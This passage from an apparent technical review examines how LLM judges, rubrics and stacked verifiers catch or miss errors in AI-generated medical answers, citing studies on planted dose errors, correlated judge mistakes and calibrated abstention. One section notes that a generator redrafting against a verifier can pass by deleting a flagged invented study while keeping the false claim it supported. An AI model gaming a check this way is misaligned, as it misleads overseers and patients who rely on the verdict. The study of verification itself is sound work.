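Every judge caught fewer faults with the incomplete record than with no record at all, and the same happened when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half. When a judge missed a fault, it nearly always passed the answer without comment. When the researchers added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of reasons a judge could give, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, but the other judges each used it on three or fewer.

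Changing the record's wording from "in force" to "no replacement recorded" made little difference, even though the new wording was true. Labelling the record as unverified or warning that it was incomplete led three judges to catch most of the errors they had stopped catching. Claude had stopped catching only eight errors, too few for its improvement to be statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Gemma improved little.

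The warning also brought back the false alarms. Given only the texts, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of the 48 decoys and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 6. Neither flagged any when the record listed the decoys as in force, but with the warning they again flagged 8 and 6. The record was correct about every decoy, so a judge that weighed it against the texts would have had no reason to change its verdict. The warning seems to have made the judges stop relying on the record rather than use it more carefully. Some of these false alarms are debatable because a few of the amendments introduced a new version of the technology.

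The main judges flagged almost none of the date controls. In an earlier trial, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but also flagged 43 of 48 date controls, so it was flagging nearly every old standard. Without those controls, it would have looked about as good as the leading models.

Relying on an official-looking record is reasonable if nothing suggests that it has gaps, so the hidden gaps are much of the problem. The test was also small, with 36 different deleted replacements across the two rounds, and it covered only internet standards. New standards often repeat the title and much of the abstract of the ones they replace. When the titles differed, Claude caught only 7 of 15 outdated standards from the texts, and Gemma caught 2. An amendment to a contract may look nothing like the original, so judges could do worse on contracts even without a misleading record.

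### What to supply and how to label the gaps

A verifier needs the exact passage an answer relies on, with its date and version, and enough surrounding text to show whom it applies to. For advice to an individual, it also needs the relevant parts of the patient's record or the client's file. It should also get a reference answer if one exists, though references can be incomplete. Feng and colleagues' grader accepts answers that match the reference and checks the others against separately retrieved facts. On general-knowledge questions, its error, averaged over right and wrong answers, was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best grader that used references alone.

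Software should look up whether a document has been replaced. If the record lists a replacement, the software can flag the old document without using a judge. If it lists none, the judge should receive both documents where possible and a true statement of the record's limits, such as "This record was last updated on 1 November and may omit replacements." Shah and colleagues' results suggest that the phrase "no replacement recorded" isn't enough. They advise testing each judge with links deliberately removed from the record, and counting false alarms as well as catches, because the same warning affected models very differently.

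A verifier needs separate labels for claims that the documents contradict, claims on which the documents conflict, claims they don't address and claims it couldn't check because it lacked access. Treating the last three groups as approved hides the gaps from people who rely on the check. A hospital could send claims in these groups to a pharmacist when they concern a dose, and release the answer with a visible note when they concern something minor.

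## Which errors do written criteria fail to register?

Even a verifier with the right knowledge and documents can pass a faulty answer if its instructions don't cover the fault. Developers often write those instructions as a rubric. A judge model decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, then software adds up the points and divides by the highest possible total.

Suppose a patient with an underactive thyroid asks how to start taking levothyroxine, a replacement hormone. One answer gives a starting dose of 50 micrograms a day. Another is identical except that it gives 5,000:

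| Criterion | Points | Answer with 50 micrograms | Answer with 5,000 micrograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levothyroxine as the usual treatment | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Advice to take it on an empty stomach | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Advice to have a blood test after six to eight weeks | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Warning to seek help for chest pain | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Advice to stop once symptoms improve | −6 | 0 | 0 |

Both answers score 17 out of 17, although one contains a hundredfold overdose. The judge applied every criterion correctly, but none of them covers the dose.

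### One planted error per answer

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how often this happens on three medical benchmarks. They used 500 of the 5,000 conversations in the first, OpenAI's HealthBench, where physicians wrote most of the criteria to fit a single conversation each. The second, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks from clinicians' work, and physicians wrote its rubrics too. The third, LiveMedBench, draws its cases from online medical consultations and uses rubrics written by a language model.

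OpenAI's o3 answered the questions. Two models then decided which of 13 types of medical error could plausibly fit each answer, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite planted one error without seeing the rubric. A program checked that the edit was small, and another model checked that the error was present and could affect the patient's care. This produced 6,344 pairs, each with an original answer and a faulty version. The judge was GPT-5.4 on HealthBench Professional and GPT-4.1 on the other two.

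Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a pharmacist, examined 117 HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80% of reviews, they judged the planted error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They were unanimous about wrong doses, wrong thresholds and advice to wait when a patient needed care, but split over invented evidence. For example, one answer cited a made-up registry study to support a correct figure about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to have the operation.

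Farrow and colleagues summarise the scores with a paired AUROC, which is the share of pairs in which the original answer scores higher, plus half the share of ties. A value of 1 means that the original always wins, and 0.5 means that the scores don't favour either version. On HealthBench the original won 31.1% of pairs and tied in 57.7%, which gives about 0.60:

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Faulty answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
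|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three. A planted error was less likely to affect any of the criteria in HealthBench Professional because it has only about two per question, compared with more than eleven in HealthBench.

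The choice of judge made some difference. On a second set of HealthBench pairs, with errors planted by another model, the paired AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither judge scored the original higher in most pairs.

### Which errors cost points

The next table gives the HealthBench results for 12 of the 13 error types. It omits failure to ask for necessary information, which had only six pairs. The last column gives the share of faulty answers for which the rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered content, according to a majority of three models.

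| Planted error | Original scored higher | Faulty answer scored higher | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 72.8% | 3.7% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 5.6% | 45% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 4.6% | 47% |
| Needless advice to seek urgent care | 46.6% | 11.6% | 47% |
| Omitted step or warning | 33.6% | 10.6% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 12.7% | 41% |
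| Conclusion applied too broadly | 20.3% | 9.9% | 64% |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 19.9% | 11.6% | 72% |
| Unjustified certainty | 17.8% | 9.6% | 79% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 19.0% | 14.2% | 80% |
| Wrong threshold or target | 15.8% | 12.3% | 88% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 15.6% | 95% |

A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can expect a good answer to address urgency, but it is much harder to predict which doses, blood-pressure targets or test limits an answer will mention. Added errors, such as an invented study or an extra diagnosis, are even harder to catch with a rubric because the answer still contains all the required content.

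Some of the apparent successes are probably chance. When GPT-4.1 regraded the same HealthBench pairs on another day, the result changed for 13% of them, for example from a tie to a win. The original answer scored higher than the one with a wrong dose in 19.9% of pairs and lower in 11.6%, so grading with the rubric may catch few dosage errors.

A relevant criterion doesn't guarantee detection either. Farrow and colleagues counted a criterion as relevant to a dosage error if it mentioned the drug, whether or not it stated the dose. On these criteria, the original answer did better than the faulty one only 23 percentage points more often than it did worse.

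On HealthBench, questions with more criteria produced fewer ties but no better paired AUROC, because the extra criteria broke some ties in favor of the better answer and others in favor of the worse one. Judging errors could produce this pattern, since a longer rubric gives the judge more chances to misapply a criterion.

### Specific facts or general principles?

A criterion such as "gives a starting dose of 25 to 50 micrograms" specifies what the judge should look for, but covers only errors in that dose. A broader criterion such as "the answer must be medically accurate" covers every factual error, but doesn't supply the facts the judge needs to recognize one.

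Farrow and colleagues tested this trade-off on 490 pairs of right and wrong answers from MedHallu, a set of medical research questions. They compared three kinds of rubric. One had the same 12 general criteria for every question, several of them about accuracy. A program called OpenRubrics wrote broad principles for each question, and another called RubricHub wrote about 29 criteria per question, mostly naming facts that the answer should contain. The table gives the paired AUROC:

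| Judge | Same general rubric | Broad criteria for each question | Specific facts for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 | 0.626 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.669 | 0.826 |

Results with the general rubric depended heavily on which model was the judge. Given specific facts, the small Qwen model did almost as well as GPT-4.1 with general criteria. Removing the factual criteria from RubricHub's rubrics for the hardest questions raised GPT-4.1's tie rate from 3.6% to 39%.

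GPT-4.1 did worse with broad criteria written for each question than with the fixed general rubric. Most of the fixed rubric's success came from its criteria on factual accuracy and guidelines, so a rubric can make a knowledgeable judge less accurate if it draws attention away from these criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a similar result from JudgeBench, the test of choosing between a right and a wrong answer, where poorly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%.

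The specific rubrics had an unusual advantage because RubricHub received most of the abstract of the research paper that each right answer came from. A small model that only checked whether an answer agreed with this text did nearly as well as the rubrics. The experiment therefore shows the value of knowing the relevant facts in advance, which is much harder when a patient asks a new question.

Judge models also apply general criteria less consistently. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other more on question-specific criteria (kappa 0.75) than on criteria shared between questions (kappa 0.31). *RubricEval* (2026), a test of how judges apply individual criteria, also found most judges weak on topic scope, quality and task completion, which have no clear standard.

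General criteria still detect some errors. They detected wrong treatments about as well as the relevant specific criteria did, and needless advice to seek urgent care at least as well. They detected wrong doses and thresholds no better than chance.

### Naming the error in advance

One remedy is to list the errors. Farrow and colleagues turned each of their 13 error types into a criterion that deducts points, and GPT-4.1 checked the HealthBench answers against this list. It flagged 90.6% of the answers with invented evidence, 86.4% of those with needless urgency and 61.8% of those with wrong treatments, but only 30.8% of those with wrong doses, 16.7% of those with wrong thresholds and 2.2% of those with omissions. Detecting a wrong dose also requires the correct dose, which a list of error types doesn't provide.

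Most of the new criteria rarely matched an original answer. The exception was failure to ask for information, which GPT-4.1 found in about 45% of the originals.

The high figure for invented evidence is misleading. Farrow and colleagues took 30 of the faulty answers and replaced each invented study with a real one published after 2024. GPT-4.1 still labelled the evidence fabricated in 29 of them, in one case on the grounds that 2026 was in the future. It did the same in 8 of 10 answers with real studies from before 2024. The judge seems to have treated almost any specific study as an invention. It probably raised few false alarms on the original answers because few of them cited a specific study. In a medical chatbot that cites recent research, this criterion would block many of the best-supported answers.

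### Searching for evidence

Farrow and colleagues also tried a form of claim-by-claim checking on 380 HealthBench pairs whose two versions had tied on the rubric. GPT-4.1 found about 32 claims per answer and checked them with Google searches. The researchers excluded omissions, which leave no claim to check.

The system picked out the planted error as a checkable claim in 88.7% of pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those. It therefore caught about 78% of the planted errors, all of which the rubrics had missed. It caught 83% of the dosage errors.

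However, in 55.3% of the pairs it also found the original version of the same claim unsupported. Some of these flags may be correct, because nobody had verified the original answers. But a false alarm on one claim is enough to stop an answer, so even rare false alarms would stop many sound answers when each has 32 claims. The same problem arises when checking the steps of a long solution.

Searching catches errors that the rubric's writer didn't foresee, but in this form it isn't accurate enough to decide alone which answers to release. It could instead mark claims for a pharmacist to look up. Farrow and colleagues call the experiment a prototype and suggest searching a medical collection rather than the open web.

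### Missing information

Rubrics are more likely to detect omissions than additions because most criteria describe content that an answer should include. In the HealthBench results, the original answer scored higher than the altered version in a third of pairs when the alteration was an omission, but in only about a fifth when it was an extra diagnosis or invented evidence.

Judges without such a list have the opposite weakness and detect omissions less well than additions or alterations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on clinical notes written from consultation transcripts. Their evaluation set had 293 notes with one fact removed and 202 with something added or altered, each paired with a clean version. Across eight ways of instructing a judge that read the transcript and note together, scores on the same paired measure ranged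 from 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

Telling the judge to look for missing information hardly helped. Judges given this instruction and asked for a yes-or-no verdict flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones. Fox and colleagues argue that a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to examine.

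Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. A version with separate calls for these steps detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean notes. A single-call version detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions, and they did badly when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading. As expected, a simpler checker that only looked for transcript facts in the note was better at finding omissions than additions.

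The weakness may be specific to models. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing draft messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

### Writing criteria for a new case

A list of facts from a transcript is in effect a rubric written for one case. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tried to generate such rubrics for due diligence, the document review a company does before buying another company or signing a large contract. They compared criteria written by GPT-5.6 Sol with the 58 to 73 criteria that senior professionals wrote for each of four tasks.

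A single request to the model produced criteria covering about 78% of the professionals' list. Searching the documents in several ways, such as clause by clause or by following a company's name from one document to another, raised coverage to 87.6%. These searches also produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task. When software ranked the candidates and kept the top 60, coverage fell to 34.9%, although the best possible 60 would have kept it at 87.6%.

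The ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others in the pool, which tends to keep several versions of an obvious requirement and discard an unusual one that a reviewer might otherwise overlook. Using all the candidates avoids this loss but requires hundreds of verdicts on each document, any of which can be wrong. The figures are approximate because a model, not a lawyer, decided which criteria matched.

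### Criteria that judges misapply

Even when the rubric contains the right criterion, the judge has to apply it correctly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 such decisions, some about long research reports and others about records of AI agents' work on software. Two groups of people labelled every case independently and then resolved their disagreements.

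Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the reports best, with sensitivity and specificity averaging 94.7%. GPT-5.4 did best on the software records, which were about seven times as long, with an average of 89.4%. The human groups' first labels averaged 94.5% and 90.5% on the same measure, so the leading judges were about as accurate as people. But the researchers had removed subjective and ambiguous criteria, so a judge would probably do worse on a criterion such as "the treatment is appropriate".

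Peng and colleagues found that the leading models made two main kinds of mistake as judges. They accepted partial evidence as full, and they added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one case, the criterion prohibited an agent from revealing its hidden instructions. The agent refused to disclose a password but mentioned the hidden rule that forbade disclosing it, and the judge passed the agent because of the refusal. In the levothyroxine example, a judge might accept "have a blood test" without any timing, or reject a correct answer because it omits the test's purpose.

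The leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, made mostly different errors, with an average overlap of 16.1% for the reports and 20.6% for the software records. A panel of different models might therefore correct some of these errors. The models' strictness also depended on the material. GPT-5.4 tended to be strict about software and lenient about reports, so a hospital can't assume that a judge that is strict about other material will be strict about medical advice.

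Checking several criteria in one call saves money but can reduce accuracy. Every model tested did worse on the software records with four or five criteria per call, often by more than 10 percentage points. Results on the reports changed little. Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict helped, but the gains mostly levelled off after three to five votes.

### From a benchmark score to a release decision

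A high HealthBench score means that a generator usually includes what physicians asked for and avoids the faults they listed. The score doesn't set an upper limit on how often the answers contain a dangerous dose, and it doesn't estimate any verifier's sensitivity. A hospital can't reuse the benchmark's rubrics for new questions, because physicians wrote them for specific conversations. It needs general criteria or criteria generated for each question as it arrives.

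The paired results may even overstate what rubric scores can do before release, when a check has only one answer to score and no correct version to compare it with. As with a reward model's scores, a faulty answer to one question can score higher than a sound answer to another, so a single cut-off may not separate them. The best of Fox and colleagues' eight designs reached 0.63 on omissions in paired comparisons, but on single notes it flagged only 8.3% of those with omissions, compared with 6.5% of the clean ones.

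Farrow and colleagues' results do not show that every check before release would miss most wrong doses. The errors in their study were planted, and natural ones may be easier or harder to notice. A verifier with the drug's label also has information that the benchmark judges lacked, and a program can compare the dose in the answer with the dose on the label.

A generally worded criterion can also check specific details. For example, "Every dose must fall within the range on the supplied label" can be written without predicting which drug the answer will mention. Applying it requires the right label and the patient's details, and it won't detect an invented study. Failing such a criterion should block an answer whatever its total score, as with the Polish exam's rule on cardinal errors.

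A hospital can test its own rubric in the same way. Pharmacists would approve a set of real answers, and someone would then introduce errors into copies of them, such as wrong doses, omitted warnings and invented studies. Running both sets through the check would show how many faulty answers of each kind it stops and how many approved answers it also stops.

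## How should several checks be combined, and when should a person decide?

An imperfect check misses some faulty answers, so developers often add another. The benefit depends on whether the checks make the same mistakes and on what the software does when they disagree.

### Adding a second check

In the example from the first section, a generator writes 1,000 answers, 50 of them seriously wrong. The verifier catches 80% of the faulty answers and wrongly stops 10% of the sound ones, so it misses 10 errors and raises 95 false alarms. Suppose a hospital adds a second verifier of the same quality and lets either one block an answer.

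If the two verifiers make mistakes independently, the new one catches 8 of the 10 faulty answers that the old one missed. It also stops a tenth of the 855 sound answers that the old one passed, which raises the total number of false alarms to about 180. If the two verifiers make all the same mistakes, they stop the same answers, so the hospital gains nothing from adding the new one.

Most pairs fall in between. Suppose the verifiers behave identically on 40% of answers and independently on the other 60%. Together they miss about 5 errors (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2) and raise about 146 false alarms (0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 180). In statistical terms, their errors have a correlation of 0.4. The residual error rate falls from 1.2% to 0.6%, whereas independent verifiers would reduce it to 0.3%.

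### How much do models' errors overlap?

When the same model checks an answer several times, its votes overlap almost completely. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes by the same Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation:

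effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The panel's nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing one judge from each model family did not help. Models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before judging made their errors more alike.

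Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and people often disagreed about the sentences. But the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test with fixed right answers.

How much verifiers' errors overlap also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Forecasts are a special case, since even perfect forecasters would all be surprised by the same unlikely events. By contrast, Peng and colleagues found that leading models made mostly different mistakes when applying clear written criteria. A hospital therefore has to run its verifiers on the same labelled answers and count how often they miss the same wrong answers, rather than rely on a correlation from another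 task.

### When more checks make things worse

Correlation between checks does more harm as the number of checks grows. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses systems that release an answer only if every check accepts it. In one calculation, half of the drafts are right, each check catches 70% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one, and the checks' misses have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 95.3% of the released answers are right, compared with 99.8% if the checks were independent.

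Each check removes the errors that are easiest to spot. The remaining errors have already passed several similar checks, so the next one is less likely to catch them. If some errors can pass every check, adding more checks will not remove them.

Adding checks can even raise the share of released answers that are wrong, because the extra checks keep rejecting sound answers after they have stopped finding errors. Suppose no available verifier can detect 5 of the 50 faulty answers, and each verifier catches 40 of the other 45. With one check, 1.2% of released answers are wrong. Two independent checks reduce this to 0.72%, but three give 0.73% and ten give 1.5%. After ten checks, almost all the remaining errors are the five that no verifier can detect, while false alarms have cut the number of sound answers released from 950 to about 330.

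Han's results are mathematical and were tested on artificial data, but they suggest that a hospital with two similar verifiers should add a different kind of check, such as a program that looks up doses, before adding a third model.

### Any objection or a majority?

Software can block an answer when any check objects, when most do, or only when all do. The table applies these rules to the 1,000 answers, with a correlation of either 0 or 0.4:

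| Rule | Errors missed, independent | Sound answers stopped, independent | Errors missed, correlation 0.4 | Sound answers stopped, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10 | 95 | 10 | 95 |
| Two checks, either may block | 2 | 180 | 5 | 146 |
| Two checks, both must object | 18 | 10 | 15 | 44 |
| Three checks, any may block | 0.4 | 257 | 4 | 192 |
| Three checks, majority decides | 5 | 27 | 7 | 54 |

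A majority vote of three checks misses fewer errors and blocks fewer sound answers than a single check. Blocking an answer when any one check rejects it misses fewer errors still but blocks several times as many sound answers, so it suits cases where a missed error would do serious harm.

Majority voting helps only if each check catches more than half of the errors. Three independent checks that each catch 25% would catch only 16% by majority vote, but 58% if any one of them could block an answer. The 14 judges that Jain and colleagues tested on feedback to programming students were about this weak. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers needed expert labels to find that four was the best number.

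If any check may block, one unreliable check can ruin the result. Kim and colleagues tested looking up each reference in a bibliography in three sources:

| Rule | Invented references caught | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any source lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Most sources lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All sources lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Assuming 2% of all references are invented, 1.2% of those that pass the strictest rule are invented, compared with 1.6% for the most lenient. For this small improvement, the strictest rule flags nearly three-quarters of the real references.

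A majority vote also reinforces mistakes that most judges share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the verdicts of eight judge models on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On competition mathematics, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers, and the majority of nine such calls accepted 53.4%. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges agreed less on wrong answers, the majority of nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call.

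A close vote can show where a person is needed. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) tested panels that judged computer code. The panels wrongly rejected 33.7% of correct programs when the vote was close and 7.5% when it wasn't. They wrongly accepted 53.6% of faulty programs when the vote was close and 39.1% when it wasn't. Sending close votes to a person would therefore catch many false alarms, but it would miss the many faulty programs that panels accepted by a clear margin.

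### Does every stage add its own error rate?

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* that chains of judges should be short. They state that each added stage raises the compound error by roughly its own error rate. In their example, three judges check a hospital discharge summary in turn, for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. If each judge errs on 15% of summaries, independently of the others, the probability that at least one errs is 1 − (1 − 0.15)³, or 39%.

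That calculation is correct when every stage has to be right. For example, one model might extract a dose from the text, another find the limit for that drug and a third compare the two. A mistake at any stage will usually make the result wrong. Even then, each stage adds less to the share of summaries with a mistake than the one before (15, 13 and 11 percentage points), because some of the new mistakes fall on summaries that already have one.

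Li and colleagues' statement doesn't hold for checks that look for the same fault. When any verifier can block an answer, adding a second reduces missed errors from 10 to 2. Only false alarms grow roughly as they describe, from 95 with one verifier to 180 with two and 257 with three. When all the verifiers must object to block an answer, false alarms fall, but missed errors grow from 10 with one verifier to 18 with two and 24 with three. Requiring two of three verifiers to object reduces both compared with using one.

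A later stage also adds little error if it handles few cases. In one version of Kim and colleagues' reference checker, the first stage decided 882 of 1,119 cases and passed the 237 uncertain ones to the second stage. If the second stage had erred on 15% of those, it would have gotten about 3% of all cases wrong.

Correlated errors have opposite effects in a chain of judges and in a majority vote. In a chain, correlation should lower the compound error, because the judges' mistakes then fall on fewer summaries. Li and colleagues write that it increases the error, but their formula gives about 19% at a correlation of 0.6, compared with 39% for independent judges. The formula is unreliable for strong correlations. If the judges always erred together, the chain's error would equal each judge's 15%, but the formula gives 6%. In a majority vote, correlation increases the error. By their formulas,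 three judges reach the wrong majority verdict 6% of the time if they are independent and 11% of the time at a correlation of 0.6.

The value of 0.6 comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often. The 60% figure leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, so it isn't a correlation between errors. It also doesn't apply to pass-or-fail verdicts, where two judges that are both wrong always agree.

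Li and colleagues propose using at most three stages and limiting the whole system's error to 30% for research and teaching, 10% where a person must verify the output, and 5% where the output may directly affect a patient's care. Three stages with 15% error each would already exceed the 30% limit. Li and colleagues call these values preliminary, and nobody has tested whether systems that meet them are safer.

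A single limit on wrong verdicts also combines missed errors with false alarms. If 4% of answers were faulty, a verifier that approved everything would be wrong on 4% of answers and meet the strictest limit. Two verifiers that can each block an answer would let far fewer errors through, but their false alarms would push them over even the 10% limit. Separate limits on the residual error rate and the share of sound answers blocked would avoid this.

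### Redrafting until the verifier accepts

Many systems send a blocked answer back to the generator and check the new draft. If every new draft has the same chance of being right, redrafting lets the system answer more questions but doesn't change the share of released answers that are wrong. That share is the residual error rate from the first section, which depends only on the generator's error rate and the verifier's sensitivity and specificity. In the example, users would eventually receive 988 right answers and 12 wrong ones, instead of 855 and 10.

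Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes redrafting more dangerous. Suppose the generator always gets the same 50 questions wrong, and the verifier has an independent 20% chance of missing the error in each draft. Within three attempts, a wrong answer will pass for about 24 of the 50 questions, raising the residual error rate from 1.2% to 2.5%. Within ten attempts, a wrong answer will pass for about 45 of them, so the check will block errors on only about five.

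A verifier's feedback can improve an answer if the generator corrects the mistake. But the generator can also pass the check by removing whatever the verifier flagged. For example, it might delete an invented study but keep the false claim the study was meant to support.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how often programs that pass a basic set of tests fail a much more thorough set. Models rewrote short programs until they passed the basic tests. Passing programs by weaker models failed the thorough tests more often than those by stronger models. Several of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they had.

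Iyengar extends this analysis to language-model judges and reward models. If the system makes *N* independent drafts and picks at random among those the verifier accepts, the probability that the user receives a right answer is:

(share of accepted drafts that are right) × [1 − (1 − share of drafts accepted)^N]

As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the share of accepted drafts that are right sets the upper limit. Iyengar also found that GPT-4o's errors were more likely to pass the basic tests than weaker models' errors (31% compared with 1.5% for the weakest model). This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' result because GPT-4o makes far fewer errors.

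### A release rule based on costs

How often a system should redraft, block or escalate depends on how much good or harm each outcome does. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as 1 and no program as 0, and subtracted between 0 and 8 for a faulty program that passed the tests. With a realistic penalty for faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computing were free. For some weak models it was zero, meaning it was better not to use them.

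The same reasoning gives a rule for releasing an answer. Let *q* be the probability that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss if a user receives a wrong answer, *B* the cost of leaving the user without an answer, and *H* the cost of a human review. Let *m* be the share of faulty answers that the reviewer misses, and assume that the reviewer corrects the others and approves all sound answers. The expected costs are:

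- release: qL
- block: B
- human review: H + qmL

The system should choose the cheapest. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1,000 units, a block 50 and a review 10, and the reviewer misses 20% of errors. It is then best to release answers with a *q* below 1.25%, block those above 20% and have a person review the rest. With two verifiers whose errors have a correlation of 0.4, the 1,000 answers fall into three groups:

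| Verdicts | Answers | Share faulty | Cost of release | Cost of block | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 809 | 0.6% | 6 | 50 | 11 |
| They disagree | 112 | 8.6% | 86 | 50 | 27 |
| Both object | 79 | 45% | 446 | 50 | 99 |

With these costs, the hospital should release the answers that both verifiers accept, review those that only one accepts, and block those that both reject. Blocking is better than review for the last group because the reviewer would still approve too many bad drafts. It might be better for a pharmacist to answer those questions without seeing the draft.

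The weights given to each kind of error are invented, and real ones vary by question. Leaving someone with chest pain without an answer is far worse than withholding advice about vitamins, unless the system at least tells them to seek urgent care. But writing down even rough weights forces a hospital to decide how many false alarms it will accept to prevent one harmful answer.

The rule also requires knowing *q*, which means having experts label a sample of answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines a few human labels with many judge verdicts to estimate the generator's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. The method keeps the judge's error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. Estimating these rates separately for answers on which the judge was more or less confident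 reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested.

These measurements go out of date when the generator changes. Iyengar compared wrong answers from two Llama models and found that, at a fixed cut-off, 16 of 19 reward models passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers. The difference disappeared when the cut-offs were reset so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed.

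### What calibrated abstention guarantees

Some systems give no verdict and pass the case on when a confidence score falls below a threshold. A high score alone is weak evidence that a verdict is correct, so developers calibrate the threshold on cases with known answers.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes one way to choose a confidence threshold for the judge. The method starts with a very strict threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it. It uses this count to calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for the limited number of cases. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the upper limit exceeds the target.

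Jung and colleagues tested a system in which cheaper judge models compared pairs of summaries and passed the pairs they were not confident about to stronger models. They used 500 labelled pairs for calibration and set a target of 90% agreement with people. The system gave a verdict on 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 repetitions. When GPT-4 instead gave a verdict whenever it reported at least 90% confidence, it met the target in only 42% of repetitions. The target measures agreement with people's preferences, so meeting it would not protect a patient from an error that the labellers also missed.

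Strict targets require many labels. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of released answers are wrong, a hospital needs about 300 labelled answers that scored above the threshold, all of them correct. If one is wrong, it needs about 470 in total.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) applied calibration to medical exam questions. Qwen3-8B answered each question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, but the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). Agreement between the answers can't identify these errors, so the researchers also measured whether the eight explanations supported one another and whether the model kept its answer when shown evidence against it. This evidence led the model to change 14–27% of its wrong answers but only 3–6% of its right ones.

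After calibration, the system answered about 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the target was an error rate below 15%, and answering every unanimous question would have met it on this test. The system left some unanswered because there were too few calibration questions to show that answering them all would meet the target.

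The guarantee also depends on the assumption that the calibration questions and the questions in use come from the same distribution. A hospital breaks this assumption if it calibrates on exam questions and then answers patients' messages, if it replaces its generator, or if it keeps the same threshold after a guideline changes. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate over many questions, so the rate for patients with rare diseases could be much higher.

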